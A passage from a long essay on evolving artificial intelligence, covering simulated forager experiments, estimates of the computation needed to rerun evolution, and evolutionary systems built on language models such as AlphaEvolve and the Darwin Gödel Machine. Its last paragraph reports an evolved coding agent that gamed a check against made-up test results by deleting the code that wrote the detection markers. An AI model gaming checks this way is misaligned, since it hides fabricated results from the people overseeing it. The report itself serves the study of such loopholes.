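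The compass experiment used a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. The worlds ranged from 64 × 64 squares with 128 starting agents to 1,024 × 1,024 squares with 32,768, and each run lasted two million steps or until the foragers died out. Foragers without a compass did well in the water at first, but some wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died of thirst. Their bodies stayed where they fell, so most of the biomass the foragers needed for food gradually moved from the water to the land, and the remaining population starved.

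With a compass, some foragers evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water. The researchers call this mining and counted it when the loose biomass on land fell at least 10 per cent below its peak. The table shows how many of the four runs at each size produced mining and how many ended in extinction.

| World size | Starting agents | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
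|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

In a larger set of runs at the 256 × 256 size, mining evolved in 15 of the 16 populations with a compass and in none of the 16 without one. Another 192 runs, at two other sizes, gave a similar result. At any given time, populations with a compass were about 35 times as likely to start mining as those without, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 89.

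An agent without memory can't keep a plan in mind, even though these journeys look planned. The behaviour must come from something closer to a pair of rules, such as heading for the sea when water runs low and heading inland otherwise. The compass makes those rules possible. A forager with memory might have managed without a compass by retracing its steps, so the experiment doesn't show that long-range foraging requires a sense of direction.

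A compass also helped less on maps where no simple rule led back to water. On an island or a narrow strip of land between two seas, a forager can reach water by walking steadily east or west, and all eight populations with a compass evolved mining there. Around a lake, where no such rule works, only two of four populations with a compass did, the same as without one.

Without a compass, whole populations of foragers died of thirst before they could evolve another way back to the sea. With an explicit score, the programmer could replace the dead and continue the search. The simulation would be somewhat less realistic, but the foragers would have more time to evolve a solution.

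### What vision adds

The researchers tested vision in a world covered by ocean, where foragers could attack each other. They compared foragers that could see a seven-by-seven patch with foragers that had a compass but could not see. The sighted foragers moved less, ate more often and had larger populations. In the 512 × 512 world, for example, they spent 26 per cent of their actions moving and 53 per cent eating, compared with 42 and 40 per cent for the blind foragers.

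| World size | Average population with vision | Average population without vision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 2.8 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 2.2 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 1.7 |
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 1.3 |

Vision helped more in larger worlds. It also made attacks more accurate. In the 512 × 512 world, foragers with vision attacked a third as often as blind ones but averaged 0.75 kills per attack, compared with 0.38. These accuracy figures are hard to interpret because blind foragers sometimes gathered in dense crowds, where even a careless attack would land.

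A seven-by-seven view helped more consistently than a three-by-three one, but enlarging the view to nine by nine added almost nothing. Bejjani and colleagues suggest this is because the agents had no memory, since distant squares rarely affect what a forager should do next. An agent that could remember a distant patch of food might benefit much more from seeing it. Mugan and MacIver's prey, which could plan, benefited from a longer view in cluttered surroundings.

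### Why larger worlds help

To test whether large worlds do better only because they give evolution more attempts, Bejjani and colleagues divided the same total area and starting population in three ways: four worlds of 512 × 512, sixteen of 256 × 256, and sixty-four of 128 × 128. All the foragers had a compass. Mining evolved in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but it was unreliable in the small worlds, where many populations died out. The researchers conclude that large worlds work differently and do not just average out the luck of many small ones.

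This control is weaker than it appears. Suppose that a large world behaved like 16 separate small ones, each with an even chance of evolving mining. The large world would then contain at least three successes 99.8 per cent of the time. It would also almost never die out, since all 16 parts would have to fail. Large worlds would therefore look far more reliable even if nothing new happened in them. The control does show that a programmer who wants one dependable population should prefer a large world, but if she needs only one success, she could run many small worlds and keep the best.

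Another likely advantage of a connected world is that foragers that discover something useful can spread into areas where others have failed. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, gives a related explanation in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026). He says an early accident is less likely to wipe out a large population, so useful behaviour has more time to establish itself.

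In the 256 × 256 world, populations that began with 128 foragers evolved mining as reliably as those that began with 8,192, because all of them soon reached a size that the food supply could support. Supplying more food increased that size and made mining more common. Mining evolved across a wide range of mutation sizes, but not when mutations were very small or very large.

The effect of network size depended on the size of the world. In the 256 × 256 world, the smallest networks, with about 8,000 adjustable values, always led to extinction. The largest, with about 78,000, led to extinction half the time, while medium-sized networks did well. In the 512 × 512 world, both the smallest and the largest networks consistently evolved mining. The researchers think that small networks contain fewer good solutions and large ones take longer to search, so both need more attempts. A programmer who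 tests larger networks only in a small world might wrongly conclude that extra size doesn't help.

### Changing the burdens

Better evidence on the effect of danger comes from ocean runs in which the researchers changed only the strength of an attack. Comparing the ocean worlds with the beach worlds, which had no attacks, can't isolate that effect. At full strength, one attack killed any forager it hit. When the researchers halved the damage, foragers attacked less often, and their attacks were less likely to kill. Populations grew, and foragers spent more of their time moving and eating. Halving the damage again had little further effect.

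Weaker attacks therefore shifted selection from fighting to foraging. The researchers didn't test whether either group became better at solving new problems, so the result doesn't contradict the Avida experiment in which prey that evolved with predators became better foragers. Danger also worked differently in the two experiments, because every forager here could both attack and be attacked.

In another set of runs, the researchers made young foragers more fragile. Newborns started with one health point instead of five, and all foragers healed half as fast. Populations were slightly smaller, and foragers attacked less and moved a little more, but they ate as often as before. Making early life harder had very little effect, perhaps because the young could not learn. Their networks changed only by mutation, so their behaviour was fixed at birth.

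Bejjani and colleagues found that foragers evolve more effective behaviour when they can sense more of a large world. Because no run removed ageing or reproduction, the results don't show whether the foragers needed to be mortal or to produce their own young. Walsman says it is still unknown whether a simulated octopus would need an enormous world or just a small, well-designed one.

### Comparing a body with no body

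A program without a body could also receive a compass reading, so the foragers' success is evidence more for useful senses than for bodies. The strongest argument that a body adds something beyond information is that it lets an agent choose what to sense next. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) gives the example of recognising faces. A program that receives fixed images needs many examples of faces in different positions, whereas a robot can turn its camera to centre each face.

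The study suggests that this could reduce catastrophic interference, in which learning something new disrupts what a network already knows. It doesn't compare the system with an equivalent one without a body, leaving that for future work. The example also doesn't require much of a body, since a program could shift its view of a large image the same way without a camera or neck.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, built software that displays a physical environment on a screen, with controls for acting in it. An agent designed to operate ordinary computer programs then used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard to carry out tasks meant for agents with bodies. Its entries took first, second, third and sixth prizes across four competitions. Competing systems differ in many ways besides their bodies, so the prizes don't show whether a body would have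 helped this agent.

A proper comparison would have to change the body and keep the task, information and computing budget the same. For example, agents could explore rooms containing switches and lights and work out a hidden rule that connects the switches to the lights. The rule would change in every lifetime, so agents would have to learn it. All agents would answer questions about the rule in the same way, without having to move. Four kinds of agent would separate the things that a body might contribute.

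| Agent | What it controls | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | The motors in its limbs | A view from where it stands, and signals from its joints and skin |
| Assisted walker | Commands such as "go forward", which a ready-made controller carries out | The same as the walker |
| Moving viewpoint | The position of a view, with no limbs or weight | A view of the same size and quality |
| Observer | Only its answers | A recording of what a walker saw |

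Every agent except the observer could operate switches, and the observer would see the results of a walker's choices. The moving viewpoint would travel no faster than a walker, because a faster one would gather more information. All four populations would start with the same kind of network and evolve under the same explicit score. The program would copy the best agents, and no agent would age or starve.

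The researchers would have to set the computing budget in two ways. One comparison would give each agent the same number of practice steps, to measure how much it learns from equal experience. A second would give each population the same total computing time. Because simulating limbs takes extra computing power, the moving viewpoint could then practise for longer.

Researchers should also test the agents on new problems that involve no rooms or movement, such as finding the rule behind a sequence of symbols. If the moving viewpoint did as well as the walkers on these, limbs would add nothing that the tests could detect beyond the ability to choose what to look at. If the observer did equally well, even that choice would be unnecessary. If the assisted walker did better than the ordinary walker, that would suggest that learning to control limbs had taken practice away from learning the rule.

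Supporters of embodied intelligence could object that a body changes the information itself. In the cricket robot that Ziemke describes, the spacing of the microphones filters sound before it reaches the controller, so two agents with different bodies may receive different signals in the same room. The researchers could test this by repeating the comparison and giving the moving viewpoint the walker's filtered signals. If the viewpoint's disadvantage disappeared, the body had been doing useful processing, but a program could do it instead.

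Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several bodies, because Gupta and colleagues found that some make learning much easier than others. They could then add hunger or ageing to all four kinds of agent to test those burdens separately. They should also keep the runs going until the scores stop rising. If the agents without limbs improved more slowly but reached the same level, a body would just save time. Only a gap that remained with more practice and larger networks would suggest that they needed a body.

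## The computing cost of simulating bodies and worlds

Simulating limbs and scenery uses computation that could otherwise go to testing more agents. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, a typical run trained 4,000 bodies for 5 million interactions each, so the simulator had to calculate how a jointed body moved 20 billion times. Evolving human-level intelligence would require much larger brains and perhaps a much richer world. The best-known estimates of the computation needed include the brains but not the bodies or the world, which may require more computation than the brains.

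### The cost of the brains

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power an engineer would need to repeat the evolution of nervous systems within a year. They counted neurons because testing candidates usually uses the most computing power in an evolutionary program, and a test of intelligence plausibly requires simulating a brain. The world has about 10^19 insects, and if each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons altogether. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Before farming began, humans had less than a ten-millionth of that many neurons.

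The engineer has to fit a billion years into one, so her simulation must run a billion times faster than life. If simulating one neuron for one second takes c operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers), her computer must perform

10^25 × 10^9 × c = 10^34 × c

operations per second. The value of c depends on how closely she imitates a real neuron.

| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron per second (c) | Operations per second for the whole simulation |
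|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simplified into larger units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million | About 10^40 |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | About 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end appears to be a mistake. Their lowest estimate for simulating a neuron is about one operation per second, which gives 10^34. A figure of 10^31 would require each neuron to use only one operation every 17 minutes.

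The correction strengthens their conclusion that even another century of progress at the same rate would not provide enough computing power. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that rate, reaching the printed figure of 10^31 would take almost exactly a century, so the conclusion barely holds. Reaching the corrected figure of 10^34 would take about 120 years.

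An engineer could avoid much of natural selection's waste, and Shulman and Bostrom say that for all anyone knows this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Reducing the low estimate of 10^34 operations per second by 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10^9, which a cheap phone can perform. Reducing the high estimate of 10^44 by 5 would still leave 10^39. This range is too wide to establish whether the project is feasible.

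Evolving intelligence without also selecting for bodily traits probably wouldn't provide even the smallest of these savings by itself. Under the √n rule, other traits slow the evolution of intelligence by five orders of magnitude only if there are about 10 billion of them, all equally important and independent, or if a single one counts 100,000 times as much as intelligence. Otherwise, most of the saving would have to come from better search methods and tests that need less computing. Shulman and Bostrom expect tests to need less computing because an engineer can probably measure an agent's competence without simulating its brain for a whole natural lifetime.

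### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when people would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based it on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is the amount of computation that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation:

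10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10 per cent weight in her forecast, and others have mostly used it as an upper limit.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates, whereas Cotra's is a total. The two estimates agree only if Shulman and Bostrom's neurons are the kind that takes the least computation to simulate. In that case, a computer running at 10^34 operations per second for a year would perform about 3 × 10^41 operations. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^4 operations per second per worm is about 33 per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs would give a total of 10^43.

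The largest AI systems of 2026 used far less than any of these totals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest known total, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data, which uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Such estimates could be off by a factor of 3 when the evidence is good and 31 when it is poor, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. That includes the reinforcement learning after initial training, as backslashN (2026) notes on the forum LessWrong.

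Cotra's total is therefore about 100 trillion times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Training computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate it would reach Cotra's total of 10^41 in about 22 years. Developers would have to keep finding more chips, electricity and money to sustain that growth for so long.

### Adding a world

Sempere objects that Cotra counted the computing needed to simulate the neurons but not the surroundings they respond to. To train AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the player. Likewise, someone rerunning evolution has to simulate whatever the animals see, eat and run from.

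In a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Sempere's essay, Cotra assumes that running the model will take much more computation than running its environment. This is clearly true for a model that handles only text, images or video. She is less sure about agents that need a rich simulated world, but she points out that game-playing agents use roughly as much computation as the games, and that a larger agent could still learn more from the same game.

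How much computation the simulated world adds depends on whether it grows with the number of inhabitants. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 500 billion operations per second. Running one Minecraft world for Cotra's 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 operations, which is about five times what GPT-6 Astra needed but one part in 20 trillion of Cotra's total. This figure is for a single world, which could not hold 10^21 worms.

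A participant in the discussion estimated how much computation simulating a whole planet might take. The brains in Cotra's estimate perform 10^25 operations per simulated second, so adding 4 × 10^24 for their surroundings would increase the computation by only 40 per cent. That would give every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface about as much computing power as a high-end graphics card. But if each worm needed detailed surroundings of its own, the same amount would provide only a few thousand operations per worm per second. Giving every worm a modest graphics card would raise the total to about 10^48 operations.

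The participant doubted that the worms needed so much detail. That seems reasonable if worms matter mainly as food for larger animals, but less so if the simulation is meant to repeat the early evolution of nervous systems. Another reply pointed out that animals move between squares, so the computers would constantly have to exchange information. The calculation leaves out this communication, which could slow the simulation badly even with enough processors.

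In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil uses the energy available on Earth to limit how much computation evolution can have done. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, and on this basis Erdil considers 10^45 operations a safe upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 research programme, argue that this is too generous because living things use far more energy than the physical minimum. They estimate 6 × 10^40 operations from the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 from that of the whole human body, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

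However, a computer might need to do more computing to imitate nature than nature itself did, so a limit on nature's computing does not apply to the simulation. For example, a program that simulates a waterfall has to calculate where the water goes, although the waterfall itself performs no arithmetic. Ahuja and Schmidt list another critic's estimate that simulating the Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60 operations.

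| What the computer would do | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Train GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 |
| Run one Minecraft world for 10^16 seconds | 5 × 10^27 |
| Match all animal brains, by Cotra's estimate | 10^41 |
| Match them with the 2012 paper's cheapest neurons | 3 × 10^41 |
| Give every nematode a modest graphics card | 10^48 |
| Match all animal brains with the 2012 paper's most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 |
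| Simulate the Earth's molecules | 10^60 |

Ahuja and Schmidt originally hoped to estimate how much computation simulating the environment would take, but they gave up because they could not tell how the amount would grow as more things interacted. They also noticed that an engineer who shrinks the world to reduce the computation has to guess which parts were necessary, so what evolution actually did no longer guarantees that her simulation will work.

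Erdil's main worry is that even a faithful copy of the Earth might fail to produce intelligence, because the Earth may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom discuss this observation selection effect, and the replies to Erdil's post include a way to quantify it. Suppose intelligence requires N unlikely steps in sequence. The chance of completing them all in time T is then roughly proportional to T^N, as long as the chance is small. If a planet like ours has a 10^−20 chance of producing intelligence in the time available, the engineer would need to run the simulation about 10^(20/N) times as long to have a reasonable chance of success. That is 100 times as long for ten steps, but 10^20 times as long for one. Nobody knows N, so this correction could be minor or could make the project hopeless.

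### Winfield's energy bill

The roboticist Alan Winfield estimated the cost in energy instead. Winfield (2014), in *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, suggests that simulating and testing something with a brain as complex as a human's might take 10^14 kilojoules, or 0.1 exajoules (EJ). Evolution needs many individuals, generations and coevolving species, and many runs would fail. He allowed a factor of a million for all this, which he called very optimistic:

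0.1 EJ × 1,000,000 = 100,000 EJ

People used about 539 EJ in 2010, so evolving human-level AI would take nearly 200 years of the world's energy.

Winfield's paper, *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, describes the small experiment behind these figures. An engineer might evolve a controller of about 100 neurons for a simple robot by testing 100 robots in each of 1,000 generations. A good desktop computer could do this in 10 hours, using about 9,000 kilojoules. Winfield treats such a controller as comparable to a nematode's nervous system, which has about 5,000 connections. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, so he multiplies the energy by 10^10 to 10^12. The lower multiplier gives about 0.1 EJ.

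But the 9,000 kilojoules covered all 100,000 robots, so testing one took only about 90 joules. The factor of a million therefore seems to include the population and the generations a second time. Without the double counting, the total falls to about 1 EJ, or roughly 16 hours of world energy use.

This corrected figure is implausibly low. It is based on the same 1,000 generations for a human-level brain as for a simple robot controller, and it leaves only a factor of ten for other species and failed runs. Each robot's test also took about a third of a second of computer time, whereas a test of general intelligence would have to last much longer. Winfield expected testing to need more computing as agents became more complex. So neither his calculation nor the corrected version shows whether the energy needed would be prohibitive.

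Some of the inputs are also out of date. Processors now do much more arithmetic per joule than a desktop computer did in 2014, which reduces the energy needed. Evolved controllers can now have more than 100 neurons, and the largest networks in Bejjani and colleagues' foragers had about 78,000 adjustable values. World energy use has risen since 2010. The assumption that human-level AI needs as many connections as a human brain was already doubtful, and Winfield called it "almost certainly not a safe assumption".

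Evolving bodies along with controllers can take much more computing. Winfield cites an experiment by Joshua Auerbach and Josh Bongard in which virtual creatures evolved to cross ridged, icy ground. The experiment used 100 years of processor time, although the creatures were simple and had only that one task.

Winfield also estimated the energy that natural evolution used. Counting only our direct ancestors, back to single-celled organisms, he got about 8,000 EJ, though the numbers in his table multiply out to about 800 EJ. Counting all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured, he got 5.7 trillion EJ. The true figure depends on how much of the living world our ancestors needed to become human. The first estimate leaves out the plants and insects that fed them, for example. Winfield thinks nobody can work this out. A programmer has the same difficulty deciding what to include in a simulation.

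### A cheap world with programmable robots

Lu and colleagues designed JaxLife around the abilities they wanted, advanced reasoning and tool use. They follow anthropologists who trace human intelligence to cumulative culture, so they kept the parts of the world that might let agents build on one another's work. Agents have some memory, and they can send messages and make land more or less fertile. They also age, reproduce and need energy. The terrain changes slowly, as if through shifts in climate. Lu and colleagues left out physics, chemistry and limb control, and made all agents physically identical.

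The most unusual feature of Lu and colleagues' simulation is a set of robots that agents can program by sending them messages. Robots can do most of what agents can, but they act several times per turn and use no energy. Lu and colleagues first programmed some by hand to show what was possible. One robot improved the soil as it moved, and another pushed agents around so they didn't have to walk. A row of robots could also carry out Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a line of ones and zeros. Given unlimited space and time, Rule 110 can perform any computation. A simulated world can therefore support very complex machines without realistic physics.

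In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed a diagonal strip of productive land and travelled along it. Robots moved along the same strip and helped make it fertile, and energy use rose sharply. Later the strip collapsed and energy use fell. The agents' actions also became more sensitive to messages over time. Lu and colleagues describe this behaviour as rudimentary agriculture, tool use and communication. The first two descriptions fit reasonably well, but the evidence for communication is weaker, because an agent can react to a message that means nothing and the researchers did not test whether messages helped agents survive.

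Each run lasted 65,536 steps on a single graphics processor, about a thirtieth as many as the longest runs of Bejjani and colleagues. To see how complexity changed with computation, the researchers varied the number of agents from 32 to 256. With 32 agents, no meaningful patterns appeared, and the agents, unlike those in larger populations, did not learn to eat almost constantly. Larger populations produced large-scale patterns such as the diagonal stripes. But with 256 agents, energy use rose and crashed as the agents exhausted their main food source. The land also became less fertile, and sensitivity to messages stayed near zero.

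More computation therefore produced more structure up to a point, and then overgrazing. The results also varied greatly with the starting conditions, so a few runs can't establish a trend. JaxLife shows that farming of a sort can evolve without physics, but it won't be clear which of its remaining features were necessary until someone tests them. Lu and colleagues suggest doing this by switching off features such as communication.

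### Detailed worlds and abstract ones

A programmer with a fixed budget can run a few generations in a detailed world or many in an abstract one. The breeder's equation gives a rough way to compare them. Suppose that the abstract world lets her run k times as many generations for the same money, and that scores there have a genetic correlation of r with general intelligence. Suppose also that scores in the detailed world measure intelligence perfectly, and that heritability and the strength of selection are the same in both. For each unit of computation, intelligence then improves

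r × k

times as fast in the abstract world. If that world is 100 times cheaper, it is the better choice whenever r is above 0.01. With a correlation of just 0.05, intelligence would improve five times as fast.

She gains much less if she uses the saved computation to run larger generations rather than more generations. Testing ten times as many agents would let her breed from the top 1 per cent instead of the top 10 per cent. This raises the selection intensity from about 1.75 to 2.67, so each generation makes only about 50 per cent more progress.

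This calculation favours worlds that take little compute to simulate, but r is unlikely to stay constant. Early on, almost any improvement in a network may raise both its score and its general ability. Once the agents have learned all the general skills they can in that world, further gains come from tricks that work only there, and r may fall to zero. For instance, playing hundreds of millions of games did little to help the hide-and-seek agents with new tasks. If r reaches zero, running more generations won't improve general ability, however little compute they take.

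Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial environment to work better than a close copy of our ancestors' environment. Someone who doubts that abstract worlds can produce general intelligence might still insist on a close copy, but they say complete microscopic accuracy would be infeasible. They also consider giving the agents robot bodies, so that the physics wouldn't need to be simulated. But robots can't run faster than real time, so repeating important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years.

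Separating detail from variety resolves part of this disagreement. A perfect simulation of an empty room would take a lot of computation and give agents almost nothing to learn. Gupta and colleagues used simulated physics in all three of their environments, but the ones with hills or boxes produced better bodies than the flat one. Lu and colleagues criticise earlier simulations for offering too few possibilities, since agents in them could not reasonably discuss mathematics or build advanced machines. Cotra thinks that some abstract mathematical environments could need very little computation and still be rich enough for extremely intelligent agents.

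So the programmer should probably use her computing power for varied problems before accurate physics. She may unknowingly leave out something that selects for general ability, but she could check by occasionally testing her best agents in an unfamiliar, more detailed world. If their scores there stop rising while their scores in the simpler world continue to rise, the simpler world has stopped being useful, and she can add detail. She could also simulate detail only where agents would notice it, as one participant in the discussion of Sempere's essay suggested, although the computer would then have to keep the rest of the world consistent for when they return.

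A researcher can avoid simulating a world by training agents on recorded text, images or video, which take very little computing to supply. But a recording doesn't change in response to what an agent does. One participant compared making up for this to filling in a giant lookup table, because someone would have to collect the world's response to every action an agent might try.

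## Intelligence reached without a body

Developers train large language models mostly on recordings of this kind, in text and images, and then on problems that a computer can set and mark. The models have no limbs, do not go hungry and cannot be injured, so their abilities are direct evidence on whether intelligence needs a body.

### What these systems can do

Mathematics gives the clearest cases. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay still, so the rotation maps the axis to itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar always happens in a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary geometry that can have infinitely many dimensions. The precise question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional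 complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space.

An internal Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that the operator is the limit of simpler ones acting on larger and larger finite spaces. Human experts had announced the opposite answer at least three times. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo withdrew their 2013 proof after a gap was found, and Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted another in 2023. The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-readable version of Claude's proof in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), and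 three separate proof checkers accepted it.

By October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis states that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input while producing 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words) of output.

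The discovery has no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version of the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But the question the models answered was about what is possible in principle.

Both results are in abstract fields where a proof either works or fails, and paid work is less clear-cut. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude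 Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

Fable 5 still failed on more than four fifths of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including newer ones, on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Weak eyes and borrowed legs

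If lacking a body causes problems, they are most likely to appear in seeing and moving. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31 per cent, and miscounted objects for 23 per cent.

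That 73 per cent is partly due to the exam itself, since 58 per cent of its questions include an image. But by these figures, models still gave wrong answers about twice as often on questions with images as on those without. People did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning, whereas the models were right 98 per cent of the time on mathematics and 83 per cent on vision.

More reasoning hardly improves the models' answers to visual questions. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its reliability score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. This suggests that the model loses or misreads visual details before it reasons about them.

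Other tests support the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks and attributed 53 per cent to perception, 41 per cent to missed facts that the picture only implied, and 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. In questions about whether someone could reach a thing or use it in some way, most failures came from misjudging size and fit. A supporter of embodiment could fairly point out that toddlers learn about size and fit by reaching for things and pushing them into holes. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed on 61.8 per cent of the counting questions in all three attempts. The lack of a body is harder to blame for these failures, because counting objects in a photograph seems to require good eyesight more than hands.

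The models' weakness in vision is also shrinking without anyone giving them bodies. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four near-identical versions and estimated how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. On visual questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5 per cent and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2 per cent, not far below its 98.3 per cent on mathematics. If the models saw poorly because they lacked bodies, a software update should not fix so much of the problem.

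Language models have also become better at controlling robots. In August 2025 Anthropic asked two teams of its staff, none of them roboticists, to carry out tasks with a four-legged robot. The team that could use Claude did much better, but Claude Opus 4.1 working alone could not work out how to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, with no human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the participants had completed. It adds that language models are far from having solved robotics.

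The robot came with software that handles its legs, so Claude had to connect to it, read its sensors and tell it where to go. This case resembles the "assisted walker" in the comparison proposed earlier. Fine control of limbs and hands usually needs training on robot data, but engineers often begin with a network that has already learned from text and images. The company Physical Intelligence did this with π0.5 (2025), a system that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. The system was worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of object when it was trained without data from the web. In this case the general knowledge came before the body, which is the reverse of the order in animals.

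### Evolution with a language model writing the mutations

The systems described so far learned mainly by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. Our programmer wants to evolve intelligence instead, and evolutionary methods now work on language models too.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind built *AlphaEvolve* (2025) to evolve computer programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The system then repeats a loop:

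1. Pick a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few other good ones as examples.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and ask a Gemini model for an improvement.
3. Make the changes that the model suggests and run the new program.
4. Score it and add it to the database, which keeps several separate subpopulations and preserves programs that differ from one another.

AlphaEvolve uses the ordinary evolutionary loop with explicit fitness, except that a language model writes the mutations, as in the Core War experiment of Kumar and colleagues. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer for about 75 per cent of them and improved on it for about 20 per cent. It also found a better rule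 for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

Results were worse when the researchers removed evolution and had the model keep trying to improve the original program, and also when they used only a small language model. So both selection and the quality of the mutations mattered.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves the agent that does the programming. It starts with one simple coding agent, made of a language model and some code that lets the model run commands and edit files. A model reads the log of a task the agent failed and suggests a new feature, and the agent edits a copy of its own code to add it. If the copy still works, the program tests it on coding tasks and puts it in an archive. High scorers are more likely to become parents, and so are agents with few offspring, which helps unusual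 lineages continue.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software bugs, up from 20 per cent for the original. On a second set of programming problems, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Runs without the archive did worse, and so did runs in which the agent making the changes never improved. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better ways of using an existing intelligence, such as trying several solutions and comparing them.

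It also found a loophole like those Lehman and colleagues collected. The researchers tried to evolve agents that would stop making up results for tests they had not run, and they detected made-up results by looking for special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers.

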